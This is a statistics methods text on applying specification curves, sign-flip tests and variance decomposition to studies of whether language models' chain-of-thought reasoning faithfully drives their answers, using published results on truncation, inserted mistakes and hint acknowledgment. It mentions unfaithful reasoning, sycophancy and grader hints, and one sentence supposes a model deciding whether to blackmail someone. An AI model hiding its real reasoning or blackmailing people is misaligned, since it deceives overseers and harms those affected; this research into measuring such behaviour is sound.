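Researchers testing written reasoning first need to separate the choices that require new model runs from those they can apply to stored text.

Suppose researchers want to estimate Δ, the extra chance that an answer changes after an on-policy replacement of a randomly chosen step. For each of 200 questions, they pick one step at random from the chain of thought. The table shows an invented plan in which every option for each choice has passed the checks in the previous section.

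| Choice | Options | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for accepting a replacement | Embedding differs enough from the old step's; a language model judges that the meaning differs | New edited runs |
| Temperature | 0.7; 1.0 | New edited and control runs |
| Request for the answer | Three wordings | New edited and control runs |
| Finding the answer in the text | Pattern search; language model | Rescoring |
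| Unreadable answers | Count as changed; count as unchanged | Rescoring |
| Numerical answers | Match only if equal; match if equal after rounding | Rescoring |

The first three choices give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sets of edited runs. Scoring each set in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways gives 96 specifications. With 20 continuations for each of the 200 questions, a set contains 4,000 runs, so the 12 sets need 48,000 edited runs. Control runs keep the original step, so the replacement rule does not affect them and they need only 2 × 3 = 6 sets, or 24,000 runs. The total is 72,000 runs, plus 400 to write the original chains, 200 at each temperature. A researcher who ran new edited and control sets for each of the 96 specifications would need 768,000 runs.

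Because it is uncertain whether the two temperatures are equivalent, the researchers would draw two curves of 48 specifications each.

The price depends mostly on how much the model writes. If runs average 500 tokens, 72,000 runs produce 36 million tokens, which would cost $360 at an assumed $10 per million. Runs of 10,000 tokens would raise that to $7,200. Rescoring also costs money if a language model finds the answers. At the rate Young paid for Claude's judgments, just under half a cent per chain of thought, rescoring 72,000 runs would cost about $340.

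Researchers should store the full text of every run, the step they replaced, the replacement and all the settings. If they keep only the extracted answers, they can't later try another way of extracting them. Short and colleagues recommend building the analysis from separate modules, which makes errors easier to trace. Here, one program would generate the runs, a second would extract the answers and a third would score them. Short and colleagues also list free software for the later stages, such as specr, an R package that computes and plots specification curves.

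With enough stored runs, researchers can change even the replacement rule by rescoring. They could generate one pool of continuations, as Macar and colleagues did, and apply both rules to it afterwards. If each rule accepts 80% of new steps, 25 continuations per question would yield about 20 usable runs under each rule, compared with 40 continuations for two separate sets. If each rule accepts only half, the single pool also needs 40 continuations, so it saves none.

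### Reducing the number of runs

The easiest way to save computation is to reuse the same reasoning for all three answer requests. This works if the model is asked for its answer only after it has finished reasoning, as in Lanham and colleagues' test, because the wording of the request then cannot affect the reasoning. Researchers can generate each piece of reasoning once and add each of the three requests to it. The plan then needs 16,000 edited and 8,000 control continuations, followed by 72,000 very short answers, which cuts computation by about two-thirds. The requests are also easier to compare because they follow identical reasoning. If the request is part of the original prompt, however, the model reads it before reasoning, and the researchers need all 72,000 full runs.

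When a set of specifications is too large to estimate in full, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest estimating a random subset. In the full plan, this would remove few runs, because specifications that differ only in scoring share the same runs. Randomly choosing 24 of the 96 specifications would cut the number of specifications by 75% but still require, on average, 10.9 of the 12 sets of edited runs.

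To save runs, the researchers have to sample whole sets. Choosing 3 of the 12 sets at random and scoring each in all eight ways also gives 24 specifications, but needs only 12,000 edited runs and, on average, about 11,000 control runs. However, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the three answer requests will be missing, and an 18% chance that all three sets will have the same temperature, which would leave one of the two planned curves empty. If one set contains the highest estimate, the sample has a 25% chance of including it. Krähmer and Young illustrate this loss with 1,024 simulated estimates, where the highest was 10 but the highest in a random sample of 150 was 8.

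Choosing sets so that every option appears would prevent some of these gaps. *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse?* compares three ways of sampling 26 of 528 analyses of brain recordings: at random, by stratified sampling, and by active learning, in which an algorithm uses the results so far to choose what to run next. The samples differed in how well they represented the full distribution, and the active learning sample came closest to its median. A method like this is worth using for hundreds of specifications that each take a lot of computation, but probably not for 12 sets of runs.

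With so few sets, it is usually better to keep them all and generate fewer continuations per question. If *n* is the number of questions and *m* the number of continuations for each, the standard error of Δ is approximately

√{[σ² + (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))/*m*]/*n*},

where *p* and *q* are the rates of changed answers in edited and control runs, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effect across questions. Suppose *p* is 30%, *q* is 10% and σ is 25 percentage points. With 200 questions and 20 continuations, the standard error is 2.0 points. With 5 continuations it is 2.5 points, for a quarter of the runs. Most of the error comes from which questions happen to be in the sample, and extra continuations do nothing to reduce that. If more questions are available, 800 questions with 5 continuations each would need the same 4,000 runs per set as the original plan and would lower the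 standard error to 1.2 points.

Researchers sometimes estimate every specification but plot only some of them. Krähmer and Young find that the grid becomes unreadable beyond about 200 to 300 estimates. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest hurricane estimates, the 50 highest and 200 others chosen at random. The 100 extreme estimates are 6% of the full set but a third of the plotted dots, so the results look more spread out than they are. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues instead divided 960 combinations among six curves, one for each pairing of three kinds of classifier with two statistical tests. This shows every estimate and lets readers compare the curves.

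### A small curve from published scores

Lanham and colleagues published 16 scores for truncation and inserted mistakes, which is enough to practise on. The table below is a specification curve turned on its side. Its first column corresponds to the top panel, and the other columns to the grid of choices.

| Area over the curve | Task | Truncation | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | ARC Easy | ● | |
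| 0.05 | ARC Challenge | ● | |
| 0.07 | OpenBookQA | ● | |
| 0.07 | ARC Easy | | ● |
| 0.11 | TruthfulQA | ● | |
| 0.11 | ARC Challenge | | ● |
| 0.12 | MMLU | ● | |
| 0.12 | HellaSwag | ● | |
| 0.15 | OpenBookQA | | ● |
| 0.20 | TruthfulQA | | ● |
| 0.21 | MMLU | | ● |
| 0.23 | HellaSwag | | ● |
| 0.26 | LogiQA | ● | |
| 0.31 | LogiQA | | ● |
| 0.44 | AQuA | ● | |
| 0.52 | AQuA | | ● |

The scores range from 0.02 to 0.52, with a median of 0.135. AQuA and LogiQA have the four highest scores, and both ARC Easy scores are among the four lowest, so the task makes a large difference. Scores for truncation are mostly in the upper half of the table and scores for mistakes are mostly in the lower half, but the two overlap.

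That overlap makes it hard to see that inserted mistakes score higher than truncation on every task, by 0.05 to 0.11. Sorting separates each task's two scores and puts LogiQA's truncation score above six of the eight scores for inserted mistakes. To compare two options within tasks, researchers should plot each task's two scores side by side.

This display describes the results but cannot show whether they are robust, because the tasks are different populations of questions, not interchangeable ways of measuring the same thing. A model may depend heavily on its written reasoning for algebra problems and hardly at all for school science, and both scores can be right. The median therefore depends on which tasks Lanham and colleagues included. It would be 0.22 without the three sets of school science questions (OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets). Truncation and inserted mistakes also estimate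 different quantities, so neither choice in the table belongs in a multiverse.

A true specification curve for this study would use one task and one test. It could vary the wording of the answer request, the program that splits text into sentences, and whether the average includes the last point of the truncation curve. In the pen example, that last choice moved the score from 0.30 to 0.375. Researchers could check it by rescoring stored answers, but they would need new runs to check the other two.

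### Common misreadings

The share of specifications that give a result is not the probability that the result is true. For example, 98.6% of the hurricane estimates are positive, but that does not mean there is a 98.6% chance that feminine names cause more deaths. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of multiverse plots by Hall and colleagues. A result from a single justified specification is a possible result, and appearing in a thousand specifications does not by itself make it more likely to be correct.

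For example, suppose the embedding rule for accepting replacements gives a Δ of 8 points and the language-model rule gives 14, whatever the other choices (these numbers are invented). Half of the specifications are then above 10 points. If the researchers add a second language model that accepts nearly the same replacements as the first, the share above 10 points rises to two-thirds, even though they have learned almost nothing new about the model they are testing.

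Specifications that share data can also make a result look more robust than it is. Each curve in the plan has 48 dots, but they come from six sets of edited runs, each scored in eight ways. If the scoring rules nearly always agree, the eight dots from each set will be nearly identical. Short and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting how similar the data from different specifications are. For these tests, a simple measure would be the percentage of runs that two scoring rules classify the same way.

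Another mistake is to plot estimates with different units on one axis. The hurricane specifications measured the femininity of a name either on a scale from 1 to 11 or as male or female. Suppose one specification finds 0.5 additional deaths per rating point and another finds 2.5 for a female name. The second number is five times the first, but if female names average 8 on the scale and male names average 3, both imply 2.5 more deaths for the average female name than for the average male name. Simonsohn and colleagues avoided the problem by converting every estimate to the difference in deaths between a typical feminine name and a typical masculine one.

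Tests of reasoning also report their results in different units. The score that Ye and colleagues used is a percentage of a margin, a change in how often a model gives an answer is in percentage points, and the divergence that Macar and colleagues used is in neither unit. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plotted each new estimate as a ratio to the published one, so that 1 meant exact agreement, and left one group of outcomes off the curves because it had no stable published scale. Ratios solve the problem of units, but they do not make different estimands equivalent.

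Readers can also mistake noise for an effect of the choices, because sorted estimates rise from left to right even when they differ only by chance. In the plan with 200 questions and 20 continuations, if none of the choices on one curve mattered, the highest and lowest of its six sets of runs would still differ by about two points on average, and the plot would slope gently upward. Lanham and colleagues published no error bars for their scores, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between 0.02 and 0.05 for truncation on the two ARC sets is larger than chance would produce.

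Each dot should therefore have an interval. To calculate these intervals, researchers can draw 200 questions at random from their 200, with repeats allowed, and recompute all the estimates. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of each specification's estimates. Each time they draw a question, they must include all its runs. Treating the 4,000 edited and 4,000 control runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.0, making the intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

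Overlapping intervals do not show that two specifications agree, because both use the same questions. Suppose the two replacement rules give estimates three points apart, each with an interval of about four points on either side. The intervals overlap by more than half their width. But if difficult or unusual questions affect both rules alike, those effects cancel when the researchers subtract one estimate from the other. The control runs cancel too, since both rules use the same ones. The difference then has a standard error of only about one point, so a gap of three points is good evidence that the choice of rule matters.

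## Testing the whole curve against chance

The 48 estimates on each planned curve use the same 200 questions, so a few extra changed answers in the edited runs could make nearly all the estimates positive by chance. Researchers therefore need to know how often such a curve would occur if the edits had no effect.

### Why specifications are not independent evidence

Of the 1,728 hurricane estimates, 1,704 were positive. A majority that large would be practically impossible if each estimate were a separate coin toss, but the specifications overlap. Simonsohn and colleagues accounted for this overlap and found that chance alone would produce a majority at least as large about 16% of the time (p = 0.156).

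Researchers still sometimes count specifications as if they were independent. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* reports 576 analyses of brain recordings and uses binomial tests to judge whether more than the 5% expected by chance are significant. For a group of 96 analyses, the binomial threshold is about 10.4%, or 10 significant results. That threshold is correct only if the analyses are independent.

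The error can be large. The specr R package's tutorial, *Inference with specification curve analysis*, analyzes one dataset with 24 specifications. In simulated data with no effect, the middle 95% of curves had from 0 to 10 significant results in one direction. If the 24 specifications were independent, five or more significant results would occur less than 1% of the time. The right threshold depends on how strongly the specifications are correlated, so no fixed percentage works for every multiverse.

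Averaging the p-values does not solve the problem. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* criticises this approach, which it notes Steegen and colleagues mentioned as a possible overall test. One difficulty is that the meaning of the average depends on how closely related the specifications are. An average p-value of 0.4 across 90 specifications is no evidence of an effect if they are almost identical, but if they are independent, chance would produce an average that low only about once in 2,000 datasets.

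### Shuffling the names

Simonsohn and colleagues used a permutation test, which creates datasets in which the effect is known to be zero. For the hurricanes, it has four steps:

1. Shuffle the names among the storms, leaving deaths, damage and everything else in place.
2. Estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Summarise the resulting curve in a single number, such as its median estimate.
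4. Repeat this 500 times and count how many shuffled curves are at least as extreme as the real one.

The shuffled data keep every other feature of the original, including the few very deadly storms and the links between damage and deaths. They also keep the overlap between specifications, because each shuffled dataset goes through all 1,728. If one type of regression produces too many false positives, it also does so in the shuffled data, so the test of the whole curve keeps its 5% error rate.

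The researchers summarised each curve by its median estimate, the share of estimates with the dominant sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant. They defined the dominant sign separately for each curve, as the sign most of its estimates have, because a shuffled curve is often mostly positive or mostly negative by chance.

They also applied the test to a field experiment on hiring, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. Some names were distinctively Black, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and others were not, such as Emily and Greg. Combining two regression models, three samples and fifteen definitions of a good CV gave 90 specifications. The original study had concluded that applicants with Black names received fewer callbacks and gained less from a better CV.

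| Claim | Median estimate | Share with the dominant sign | Share also significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names receive fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

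The hurricane curve looks like chance. Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 had at least 37 significant results, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The evidence on callbacks is much stronger, because none of the 500 shuffled curves matched the real one on the median or the number of significant results.

Even for callbacks, it is weak evidence that all 90 estimates have the same sign. Simonsohn and colleagues count a shuffled curve that exactly ties with the real one as half. No shuffled curve can have more than 90 estimates with the same sign, so a p-value of 0.125 means that all 90 estimates also had the same sign in a quarter of the shuffled curves. Only exact ties should count as half. *Using Multiverse Analysis to Highlight Differences in Convergent Correlation Outcomes* describes halving the entire share of shuffled results that equal or exceed the real one, which would turn a p-value of 0.08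 into 0.04.

For the claim about better CVs, one summary is significant and two are not. A researcher who chose the summary after seeing these results could report either conclusion, so the registered plan should specify which summary to use.

The test assumes exchangeability, which here means that any hurricane could have received any of the names. That is doubtful because forecasters gave Atlantic storms only women's names from 1953 to 1978. A stricter test would shuffle names only among storms from the years when both men's and women's names were in use.

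When the variable was not randomly assigned, researchers can force its effect to zero instead. In the specr package's description of this method, they subtract the estimated effect from the outcome in each specification. They then repeatedly draw rows from the adjusted data and re-estimate the whole curve, using the same rows for every specification. This works for linear models but not for logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. An early development version of specr drew too many rows, which made the p-values too small. Its developers had hesitated to offer the test because they worried that people would apply it to specifications that are not equivalent.

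### Flipping signs in tests of reasoning

Researchers who test written reasoning have an advantage here, because they decide which runs contain an edit. If the edits have no effect, then on any question the edited runs might just as well have been the control runs. Swapping the two labels turns a difference of +6 points into −6. A sign-flip test therefore works as follows:

1. For each question and each specification, subtract the rate of changed answers in the control runs from the rate in the edited runs.
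2. Choose a sign at random for each question, and apply it to that question's differences in every specification.
3. Recalculate all the estimates and summarise the curve.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

Each question must have the same sign in all specifications because the specifications share its runs. Flipping signs separately in each specification would destroy the correlation between specifications, which the test has to preserve.

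Suppose researchers have only eight questions, and each shows a positive difference under every specification. Averaged over all specifications, the differences are 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 percentage points, with a mean of 6. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign signs to the eight questions. Any mixture of signs moves every specification's estimate closer to zero, so only the original pattern and its opposite are as extreme. The p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, whether there is one specification or 48.

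If the 2-point difference were −2 instead, 4 of the 256 patterns would give a mean at least as far from zero, and the p-value would be 0.016. If the 12-point difference were −12 instead, 64 patterns would do so, and the p-value would be 0.25. With only five questions, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the differences are.

The share of estimates with the dominant sign is almost useless here. If the specifications nearly agree, most of the 256 ways of flipping the questions' signs make the estimates all positive or all negative. The median or mean estimate is a better summary.

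With 200 questions there are too many sign patterns to list, so researchers can draw perhaps 10,000 at random and include the real one in the count. The sign-flip test only averages stored differences again, so it requires no new model runs or judgments of the answers. The hurricane test, by comparison, needed 500 × 1,728 = 864,000 regressions.

Trinh and colleagues used a test of this type, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to check whether correct reasoning helped a robot controller that had received a corrupted instruction. The test ranks the differences by size, then considers every way to assign them positive or negative signs. Success rose on all ten tasks. Only 1 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns is all positive, so the one-sided p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with ten tasks.

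Exchangeability requires that, if the edits have no effect, swapping the edited and control labels on a question's runs would not change the distribution of results. This assumption is reasonable when the two sets of runs start from the same point, are equal in number and are scored the same way. It can fail if researchers filter questions by their control results. Suppose answers change 10% of the time with or without an edit, and researchers keep only questions on which none of the 20 control runs changed. The filter makes the control rate zero on those questions, while the edited rate still averages 10%. About 88% of the differences will be positive and none will be negative, so the test will almost certainly report an effect that does not exist.

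The questions must also be independent. If 50 of the 200 questions are the pens problem with different numbers, a quirk of that problem could shift all 50 differences in the same direction. Researchers should flip the signs of such a group together and count it as one unit.

### Finding which specifications show an effect

A significant result for the whole curve means that at least one specification has a nonzero effect, but does not identify which. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, developed a sign-flip method that can identify individual specifications with an effect. It limits the chance of even one false claim across all specifications, so researchers can choose a preferred specification after seeing all the results and still report a valid p-value for it. Girardi and colleagues also object that the joint test for specification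 curves is limited to simple cases related to linear models. That matters less for tests of reasoning, because researchers assign the labels themselves and can shuffle or flip them without relying on a linear model.

The simplest way to get these adjusted p-values is to divide each estimate by its standard error, flip the signs as before, and record the largest absolute value on the curve in each pattern. Researchers then compare each specification's original absolute value with these maximums. If one of 48 specifications has a value of 2.8, and the maximum reaches 2.8 in 300 of 10,000 patterns, that specification's adjusted p-value is 0.03. On its own, a value of 2.8 has a p-value of about 0.005, which the standard Bonferroni correction would multiply by 48 to give about 0.25. The sign-flip adjustment is milder because it accounts for how similar the 48 specifications are.

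PIMA assumes independent observations, but in a test of reasoning, runs on the same question form a cluster because they share its difficulty and the same earlier steps. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to clustered data. It builds on a two-stage approach described in *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Andreella, Goeman and colleagues, 2025). The researcher first reduces each cluster to one number, such as the effect estimated within it, then flips the signs of the clusters' contributions.

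In a test of reasoning, each question is a cluster, and its edited-minus-control difference can serve as the cluster's number. The simple sign-flip test already uses these differences. PIMAX becomes useful when researchers want to adjust for features of the questions, such as their difficulty or the length of the original chain of reasoning.

Vesely and Andreella compared PIMAX with conventional mixed models, which make explicit assumptions about how effects vary between clusters. They simulated 20 to 40 clusters with 10 or 20 observations each and analysed the data with 100 related specifications. When there was no effect, the conventional models found one too often, even after a correction for multiple tests. PIMAX stayed within its 5% error rate, allowing for simulation noise. The version of PIMAX that averages results over specifications detected real effects more often than the version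 that uses only the largest result. PIMAX's control of the error rate is approximate and improves with the number of clusters, so these simulations give no support for using it with eight questions.

The adjustment can also be severe when researchers test many things at once. In survey data on disability among older Italians, Vesely and Andreella fitted 48 models and tested every predictor in each, making 408 tests. The interaction between sex and age was significant in all 48 models before the adjustment and in none afterwards. The adjustment covered all 408 tests, so each one needed much stronger evidence, and the loss of significance does not show that the interaction depends on the choice of model. Researchers interested in one effect should register only the tests of that effect.

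Runs can cluster by model as well as by question. If 12 models answer the same 200 questions, an unusual question may affect all 12 models, and a model that ignores its written reasoning will have small differences on all of the questions. Vesely and Andreella leave this crossed structure to future work. Researchers who want to draw conclusions only about those 12 models can average each question's difference over the models and flip signs by question.

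To generalise to other models, researchers would have to flip signs by model, and few studies include enough models to do this. With the three models that Ye and colleagues tested, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2³ = 0.25. Even 12 models may provide little independent evidence if several belong to the same family and were trained on similar data.

### Effects too small to matter

The main objection to all of these tests is that an effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible. Almost any change to a model's text will alter some answers, and enough data will make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Suppose Δ is 0.5 points, or one extra changed answer in every 200 runs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.1 points, so the estimate would be about five standard errors from zero. Rohrer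 and colleagues also question whether the null hypothesis for a whole specification curve is sensible and whether it matches how researchers interpret the result.

A better test is whether the effect exceeds the smallest one that would matter. Researchers have to choose that threshold before they see the results, and it depends on what they want to claim. If the claim is that people can correct a model by editing its reasoning, a shift of 2 percentage points is too small to be useful. If the model is deciding whether to blackmail someone, the same shift would mean 20,000 more or fewer cases of blackmail per million decisions, which could matter a great deal.

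To test against a threshold of 5 points, researchers subtract 5 from each question's difference before flipping the signs. The eight differences of 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 become 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. A quarter of the sign patterns give a mean at least as high as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.25. The data therefore provide hardly any evidence that the effect exceeds 5 points, even though they provide strong evidence of some effect (p = 0.008).

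This version needs a further assumption, because swapping the labels justifies the flips only if the edits have no effect at all. For any other value, either the true effects must be roughly symmetric around their mean, or there must be enough questions that asymmetry doesn't matter.

The robot study by Trinh and colleagues shows why it is useful to test against a number other than zero. Its p-value of 0.001 would have been the same if every task had improved by only one point. The actual improvements ranged from 10.0 points, for putting a wine bottle on a rack, to 86.7 points, for turning on a stove. Trinh and colleagues had registered a prediction that a shortfall of 5 to 15 points would remain. This gave them something more demanding to test against than zero, as a smallest effect that matters would have.

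Under their plan, a shortfall below 5 points would suggest that the robot found its target almost entirely through the reasoning, and a shortfall within the range would suggest that it relied only partly on the reasoning. A shortfall as large as the damage from corrupting the reasoning alone, which turned out to be 20.8 points, would count against their hypothesis.

Their published results for each task can be used to test whether the actual shortfall of 38.0 points could be a chance departure from the prediction. After subtracting 15 points from each task's shortfall, only 13 of the 1,024 possible ways to assign signs to the ten differences give a mean at least as high as the real one (one-sided p = 0.013). The test assumes that these differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, which is uncertain with ten tasks whose shortfalls range from 5 to 82 points, but the result is fairly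 good evidence that the true shortfall exceeds 15 points.

### Claims that an effect is negligible

Researchers who want to show that a model's answers don't depend on its stated reasoning can use an equivalence test, since a non-significant result may only mean that they had too few questions. The test checks whether the effect is smaller than a chosen threshold in both directions. If the threshold is 5 points, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that it lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

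Suppose the estimate of Δ is 1 point. If the standard error is 2 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, and the researchers can conclude that the average effect is smaller than 5 points. If the standard error is 3 points, the interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9, and they can't draw that conclusion. An ordinary significance test would give the same result in both cases, because neither estimate is significantly different from zero.

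Trinh and colleagues registered one side of such a test. They planned to rule out a shortfall of 15 points or more if its upper 95% bound was below 15 points. The bound was 51.2 points, so they could not rule it out.

The claim that an effect is negligible whatever the choice of method requires every specification on the curve to pass the test. Suppose one rule for accepting replacements gives an estimate of 1 point and another gives 4 points, both with standard errors of 1.5. The intervals run from −1.5 to 3.5 and from 1.5 to 6.5, so the second estimate fails the test and the claim is not supported, even though the two estimates average only 2.5 points. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim can be wrongly accepted only if a specification whose true effect is beyond the threshold passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

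Passing the test shows only that the average effect is small. A Δ of 1 point could come from an edit that changes half the answers to one question in 50 and has no effect on the other 49. Researchers should therefore publish the difference for each question and run new tests on any question where it is unusually large.

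## Measuring which choices cause the spread

The grid under a specification curve shows roughly which choices move the estimates, but readers can miss effects that depend on several rows at once. Dividing the variance of the estimates among the choices measures how much each one contributes to the spread. This was easy in the invented example of four estimates near the start because each choice had the same effect regardless of the other, but real choices often interact.

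### Eta squared and the Sobol indices

Eta squared is the share of the variation that goes with differences between a choice's options. For a choice *A*, it is

*η*²(*A*) = SS(*A*)/SS(total).

SS(total) is the sum of the squared distances between each estimate and the overall mean. SS(*A*) is the same sum with each estimate replaced by the average of all estimates that use the same option for *A*.

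The table shows invented values of Δ, in percentage points, for two wordings of the answer request and two rules for unreadable answers. Many edited runs have no readable answer under the first wording, but all have one under the second.

| | Unreadable counts as unchanged | Unreadable counts as changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wording | 10 | 30 |
| Second wording | 30 | 30 |

The overall mean is 25, and SS(total) is 225 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 300. The two wordings average 20 and 30, each 5 points from the mean, so SS(wording) is 4 × 25 = 100 and eta squared is one third. Eta squared for the scoring rule is also one third. The remaining third is their interaction, because the scoring rule changes the result only under the first wording.

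Engineers and modellers use two related measures, the Sobol indices. If *Y* is the estimate, *Xᵢ* is choice *i* and *X*₋ᵢ stands for all the other choices, the first-order index is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*])/Var(*Y*),

and the total index is

*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)]/Var(*Y*).

The first-order index averages over the other choices and then measures the spread between options. When every combination is present and equally weighted, it equals eta squared. The total index holds the other choices fixed, measures the spread between options, and averages those spreads. In the table, the scoring rule produces a variance of 100 under the first wording and 0 under the second, for an average of 50. The overall variance is 75, so the rule's total index is two thirds. The difference between a choice's two indices is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving that choice.

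Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines both indices, building on his 1990 paper in Russian. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) credits the total index to Homma and Saltelli. Sobol′ warns against ranking inputs by first-order indices when these add up to much less than 1. For example, two chemical elements may each have little effect on a result, while compounds that contain both have a large effect.

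Sobol′ designed his indices for continuous inputs, which researchers can only sample. A multiverse has a finite list of options, so researchers can calculate the indices exactly from a full set of estimates. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing specifications that differ in only one choice. It also covers incomplete grids. For example, if a similarity threshold exists only for the embedding rule, researchers should calculate the threshold's importance only over the specifications that use that rule, and report what share of the multiverse those specifications make up.

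### Choices that matter only in combination

An extreme case in the hurricane data is the choice between measuring damage in dollars and as a logarithm, for which Rewolinski and colleagues found a first-order variance of 0.001 and a total variance of 1.035 (before dividing by the overall variance). Switching this option with everything else fixed typically changed the estimate by about two additional deaths, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the average change was less than 0.1. This fits Linde and colleagues' finding that the consistently negative estimates came from a combination of four options.

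Many researchers instead regress the estimates on the choices, without interaction terms, and treat the coefficients as measures of each choice's importance. In the hurricane analysis, that regression explained only about half of the variance in the estimates and ranked the damage option last of seven choices, although that option had the third-largest total effect.

Interactions may also explain why the 73 teams that studied immigration and social policy disagreed so much. The original analysis explained only 5% of the variance in their results. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, sampled from 2.7 million models built from 14 of the teams' choices. The choice of countries accounted for about 23% of the variance on its own and the choice of outcome for 7%. Interactions within four pairs of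 choices accounted for another 18%. Saltelli and colleagues attribute the remaining 52% to interactions among three or more choices, though some of it may come from pairwise interactions too weak to pass their threshold for approximation error. Miao and colleagues found that no single choice separated the positive from the negative estimates among 4,392 specifications in the AI agents' analyses of a similar question.

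However, the two choices with clear effects of their own, countries and outcome, both change what the analysis estimates. A variance decomposition assigns shares to them just as it does to choices between equivalent ways of coding a variable, so researchers need to separate the two kinds of choice before they run it.

### Two tables from tests of reasoning

Published tables are enough to compare two cases. Young reports acknowledgment rates for five types of hint under two classifiers, the program with its panel and the Claude judge. For each hint, the table gives the average of the two rates and the gap between them. It omits the program on its own because that classifier's rates by hint do not match its overall rate.

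| Hint | Average (%) | Program and panel minus Claude judge (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 75.60 | 43.4 |
| Consistency | 52.05 | 33.1 |
| Metadata | 65.15 | −9.5 |
| Unethical | 83.90 | 9.0 |
| Grader | 79.15 | 2.9 |

The ten rates have a mean of 71.17 and a variance of 287.4. The variance of the five hint averages is 129.4. The two classifiers' averages are 79.06 and 63.28, each 7.89 points from the mean, which gives a variance of 7.89², or 62.3. The remaining 95.7 is the interaction between hint and classifier.

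The same steps work for the 16 scores from Lanham and colleagues, with eight tasks in place of the hints and two tests in place of the classifiers. The average score is 0.149 for the truncation test and 0.225 for the inserted-mistakes test. The total variance is 0.01838, of which differences between tasks account for 0.01683, differences between tests for 0.00145, and the interaction between task and test for 0.00010.

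| Share of variance (%) | Young | Lanham and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint type or task | 45.0 | 91.6 |
| Classifier or test | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Interaction | 33.3 | 0.5 |
| Total index of classifier or test | 55.0 | 8.4 |

Only the rows for the method and its interaction bear on robustness. Hint type and task have the largest shares, but a model's behaviour can really differ between hints and between tasks, so those shares are not signs of fragility.

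In Lanham and colleagues' results, nearly all of the method's effect is first-order. Inserting mistakes gave scores about 0.08 higher on average than truncating the reasoning, and the gap varied little between tasks. A researcher who had run both tests on three or four tasks could have predicted the gap on the others fairly well.

No single correction would work for Young's two classifiers, because the average gap between them, 15.8 points, is not close to the gap for any one type of hint. Sycophancy and consistency hints account for 94% of the variance between classifiers within hint types. To learn how the choice of classifier affects results for a new type of hint, a researcher would have to apply both classifiers to it.

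Both calculations weight every cell equally, although the number of chains behind Young's rates ranges from 650 for consistency hints to 3,232 for unethical ones. Weighting cells by their number of chains changes the shares to about 39% for hint type, 21% for the classifier and 40% for the interaction, making the interaction the largest. These weighted shares suit a claim about a chain drawn at random from this dataset, while equal weights are more appropriate for a claim about types of hint.

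When some combinations are missing, the shares can also depend on the order in which the factors enter the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) divides the variation in another set of chain-of-thought edits between edit type and task difficulty. These overlapped because the original design used numerical edits on only one set of arithmetic problems. Edit type accounted for 0.8% of the variation when entered first and 2.9% when entered after difficulty. Difficulty dominated either way, but if the shares had been closer, the order could have determined which factor ranked first. Testing every combination and weighting them equally avoids this problem.

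### Prompts for simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, which makes the wording of the prompt an analytic choice. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Crainic, Yee and Koh use a method they call Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. They list the defensible prompts, compute eta squared (the share of variance each choice accounts for), and test whether one choice's share is larger than another's. Their choices were the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system instructions, the temperature and the number of worked examples. The multiverse had 2,592 cells, covering six models and 600 specifications, for three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

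On gun control, framing had an eta squared of 0.160 and the choice of model 0.065, but on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who had studied only gun control might therefore have concentrated on varying the framing and used only one model.

No other choice exceeded 0.065 on gun control. If the grid was balanced, the six first-order shares add up to at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485, so more than half of the variance came from interactions or noise. Crainic and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 for the difference between framing and model. Their formula for comparing correlations gives about this value for 530 independent observations. Specifications that share the same six models are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

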